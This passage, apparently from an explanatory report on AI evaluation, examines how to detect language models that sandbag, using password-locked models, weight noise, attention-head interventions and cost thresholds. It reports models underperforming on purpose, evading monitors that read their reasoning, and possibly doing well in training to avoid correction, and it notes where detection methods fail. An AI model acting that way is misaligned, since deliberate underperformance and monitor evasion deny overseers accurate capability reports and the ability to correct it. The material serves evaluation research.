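A gain can also overstate how much a sandbagger was hiding. Oak's password raised its score on the hacking challenges by only 13 points, so more than half of the 35-point gain probably came from something else, such as learning how to approach the task. The auditors saved several versions of each model during training and kept the one that improved most on the evaluation. This tends to exaggerate gains for both honest models and sandbaggers. Testing the chosen version on new questions would correct for this.

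Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models to do well on an evaluation before running it, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. This makes sense for a capability evaluation, because the developer wants to see the model's best performance, so a gain is just as useful if the model was honest as if it was sandbagging, but in a sandbagging evaluation a gain in an honest model would be a false alarm.

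This recommendation has limits. A correct demonstration for a ten-digit code would contain the code, so the developer would have to use demonstrations about other secrets. Training on other tasks did not reveal Oak's ability, because Oak sandbagged only on the hacking challenges. Both sandbaggers came from the same original model. A model with its own reasons to underperform might be harder to change than one that researchers had locked with a password. A strategic model could also do well during training to avoid correction and continue to sandbag elsewhere.

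### Adding noise to a model

Sandbagging may depend on more delicate internal processes than the ability it hides. If so, slightly damaging the model could improve its score. Tice and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the model's weights. They increased the noise in about 100 small steps, repeated the process with five sets of random numbers, and calculated

improvement ratio = highest accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise

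The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models trying to do well, and between 1.18 and 10.29 for sandbagging models. In the Mistral Large example, two noisy versions solved all 30 problems, while the original scored 66.6%. Their reasoning also no longer mentioned the developer's note.

Some of the larger ratios are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than they look. For Phi-3-medium on grade-school science questions, the ratio was 10.29. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the original score must have been below 10%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Noise that made the model answer at random would have produced a ratio of at least 2.5 without recovering any knowledge. An evaluator should therefore check whether the improved score is above chance as well as above the original.

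Tice and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify sandbagging from the ratio. It was right 96.2% of the time on models it had not seen in training, but they don't report a separate false-positive rate. The accuracies they list for individual models imply about 11 errors in 206 cases. Half of the cases were honest, so the false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero to about 11%.

The method worked much less well in the auditing exercise. When Taylor and colleagues tried a version of it after the game, the average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where models were sandbagging and 1.038 where they were not. The standard deviations appear to be 0.116 and 0.076, so the two groups overlap heavily. If both distributions are roughly bell-shaped, a cutoff of 1.10 would catch about 48% of the sandbagging cases and wrongly flag about 21% of the others.

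### Switching off attention heads

A more targeted method disables particular attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues tested it on four models in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (2026). They gave each model the same 400 questions with honest and sandbagging prompts, and recorded which heads' outputs varied together. They grouped related heads, then switched off those that lost the most connections within their group when the model sandbagged.

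Mistral-24B scored 24.25% on general-knowledge questions when prompted to sandbag. Switching off the selected heads raised its score to 53.00%, while switching off the same number of random heads gave an average of 22.40%. For Qwen3-32B, the score rose from 27.25% to 64.75%, compared with 27.05% for random heads. The questions have four options, so both models went from around the 25% expected from random guessing to well above it.

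Niyigaba and colleagues also used a small amount of training to adjust the selected heads instead of switching them off. The next table shows the accuracy of two password-locked versions of Mistral when they are not given the password.

| Method | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 15.6% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model | 28.2% | 17.8% |
| Training the selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% |
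| Starting the model's reply | 57.0% | 50.3% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% |

Noise did very poorly here. Training the selected heads did much better than ordinary fine-tuning, but five worked examples did about as well and required no access to the model's internals. Evaluators should therefore try simple methods before concluding that an ability requires a more elaborate method to elicit.

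Niyigaba and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate. Switching off the selected heads lowered accuracy under honest prompts by at most 1.25 percentage points, so the method does little damage, but this does not show how often it would improve an honest model that had misunderstood a task. In two models, they also found that prompts asking for random answers, refusals or careful reasoning changed the connections between heads much less than sandbagging did. But they compared honest and sandbagging behaviour within the same models, whereas the auditors had to decide whether an unfamiliar model was sandbagging.

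### When the probability is high enough to act

An evaluator will rarely be certain, so the decision also depends on the cost of each error. Let P be the probability that the model has the knowledge or ability in question, C_f the cost of false attribution and C_m the cost of missed concealment. Then

expected cost of acting = (1 − P) × C_f

expected cost of not acting = P × C_m

Acting has the lower expected cost when

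P > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If missing a concealed ability is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, precautions are justified when the chance of a concealed ability is above 1/21, or about 5%. In the earlier example, the model never produced the code in any test, but the chance that it knew the code was still 9%, which would be enough to justify precautions.

A positive test does not always raise the probability of sandbagging above the threshold. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 2% chance that a model is sandbagging, and the noise test gives a ratio above 1.10. Using the rough error rates from the auditing exercise, this result is about 2.3 times as likely from a sandbagging model as from one that isn't sandbagging. It raises the probability to about 4.5%, just under the threshold. If the model also improves after training on one demonstration, the two results are not independent evidence if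 an honest misunderstanding of the task could explain both.

The threshold also depends on the action. Running another test does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so it makes sense even when the probability of concealment is very low. Publicly accusing a company of hiding its model's abilities could do serious harm if the accusation were false. If that harm were as great as the harm from missing real concealment, the threshold would be 50%.

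The formula assumes that acting prevents the whole cost of a miss. If acting prevents only a share e of that cost, the threshold becomes C_f / (C_f + e × C_m). With the same 20-to-1 costs and a half-effective precaution, the threshold rises from about 5% to 9%.

False alarms and missed abilities often harm different people. A false alarm delays the developer's product and may deprive users of a harmless service. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an example from computer security, where the company expects its safeguards to keep blocking some harmless requests because it has chosen a wide safety margin. A missed ability may harm the victims of a cyberattack or a person whose private information the model reveals, none of whom took part in the decision.

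A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore set the threshold too high. If it bears the full loss from a false alarm but only a tenth of the loss from a miss, the ratio of miss to false-alarm losses falls from 20-to-1 to 2-to-1, and its threshold rises from about 5% to 33%. An outside regulator may have the opposite bias, because the public will blame it for a disaster but may never notice the useful products it delayed. Stating both losses openly would at least let others see where the threshold came from.

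### Safety cases that depend on failure

The cost of an error is especially high when a developer uses a model's failures as an argument for releasing it. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, discuss such arguments. A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. Scheming means that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend while hiding them. They divide the risk into three parts:

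P(scheming causes unacceptable harm) = P(the AI can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(harm, if it schemes)

A developer can argue that the first probability is low because the model lacks the necessary skills, or that the third is low because the model could not do much damage. Both arguments rely on capability evaluations, so if the model sandbagged on them, the developer may have badly underestimated the risk. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a system that hides its hacking ability and is rated "medium risk" instead of "very high risk".

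A developer might also reason in a circle by ruling out sandbagging because the model did badly on tests of the skills needed to scheme, when a model with those skills could have failed the tests on purpose. Elicitation can partly solve this problem. If the developer trains the model on correct demonstrations, changes the prompts and tests versions without safeguards, and the score still doesn't rise, inability becomes a better explanation. The developer should also show that the same methods can reveal abilities in models known to be hiding them, because otherwise the failure to raise the score would prove little.

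### What developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how the results of one jailbreak test vary with the number of attempts. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model give help that it should refuse. If the test allows n attacks, the model passes only if it resists all of them, so its failure rate is a form of pass@n.

For indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, OpenAI reports an average defence success rate of 99.79% per query. If every attack had an independent 0.21% chance of working, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts. Real attacks vary in strength, so this is only an illustration of why a per-attempt average is not enough to judge the risk from repeated attempts.

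OpenAI also tested whether GPT-6 Astra could sandbag when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. The model could underperform without being detected by monitors, including those that read its reasoning. OpenAI found that it was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, so these results are evidence that it can sandbag, not that it tends to. They still make the absence of suspicious reasoning much weaker evidence against sandbagging.

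Anthropic states that its monitoring found no sandbagging by Claude Mythos 5.1. Monitoring of the model's use inside the company found other unwanted behaviour, such as working around safety classifiers, in fewer than 0.01% of the answers and actions it covered. Finding no sandbagging is weaker evidence that it is rare if the monitoring would miss many instances. If the monitoring checked 100,000 answers and actions and would detect every instance, finding none would put the upper limit on the sandbagging rate at about 0.003%. If it would detect only one instance in ten, the limit would be about 0.03%.

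Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing side tasks without being detected. It treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic also tests whether the model can deliberately take an action very rarely, which could help it keep its success rate low.

Both companies tested their models with some safeguards removed. Anthropic also used a "helpful-only" version in some tests and gave outside evaluators versions that had been trained to avoid harmful behaviour and versions that had not. Testing models with fewer safeguards makes it less likely that a refusal will be mistaken for a lack of ability, but a model could still sandbag by answering willingly and getting the answer wrong.

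Outside evaluators can run into the same problem with refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how safeguards affected independent tests of Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's own applications, a flagged prompt went to Claude Opus 4.8, and evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had answered. Through the API, which most evaluators used, the same prompt produced a refusal. Evaluators could count the refusal as a failure or send the prompt to Opus 4.8, but neither choice measured what Fable 5 could have done.

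### What others need to check the conclusion

A report on a rare success or a suspected case of sandbagging should include:

- the exact version of the model, the prompts, the sampling settings, and any safeguards that could refuse a request or send it to another model
- the number of attempts and successes on each question, with refusals and technical failures listed separately
- the guessing baseline, the results of the control questions, and the number of accepted answers that a person checked
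- every elicitation method the evaluators tried, including those that failed, with the amount of training and whether they measured the gain on fresh questions
- how often the same methods flagged models known to be honest, and how often they caught models known to be sandbagging
- which tests the evaluators planned in advance, and how many they ran in total
- the probability they assigned to concealment, the costs they assumed for each error, and who would bear those costs

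Developers should also make the individual answers available, since a summary can hide grading errors and patterns such as a preference for one option. If the answers contain dangerous instructions or private information, developers can share them with an independent evaluator instead of publishing them.
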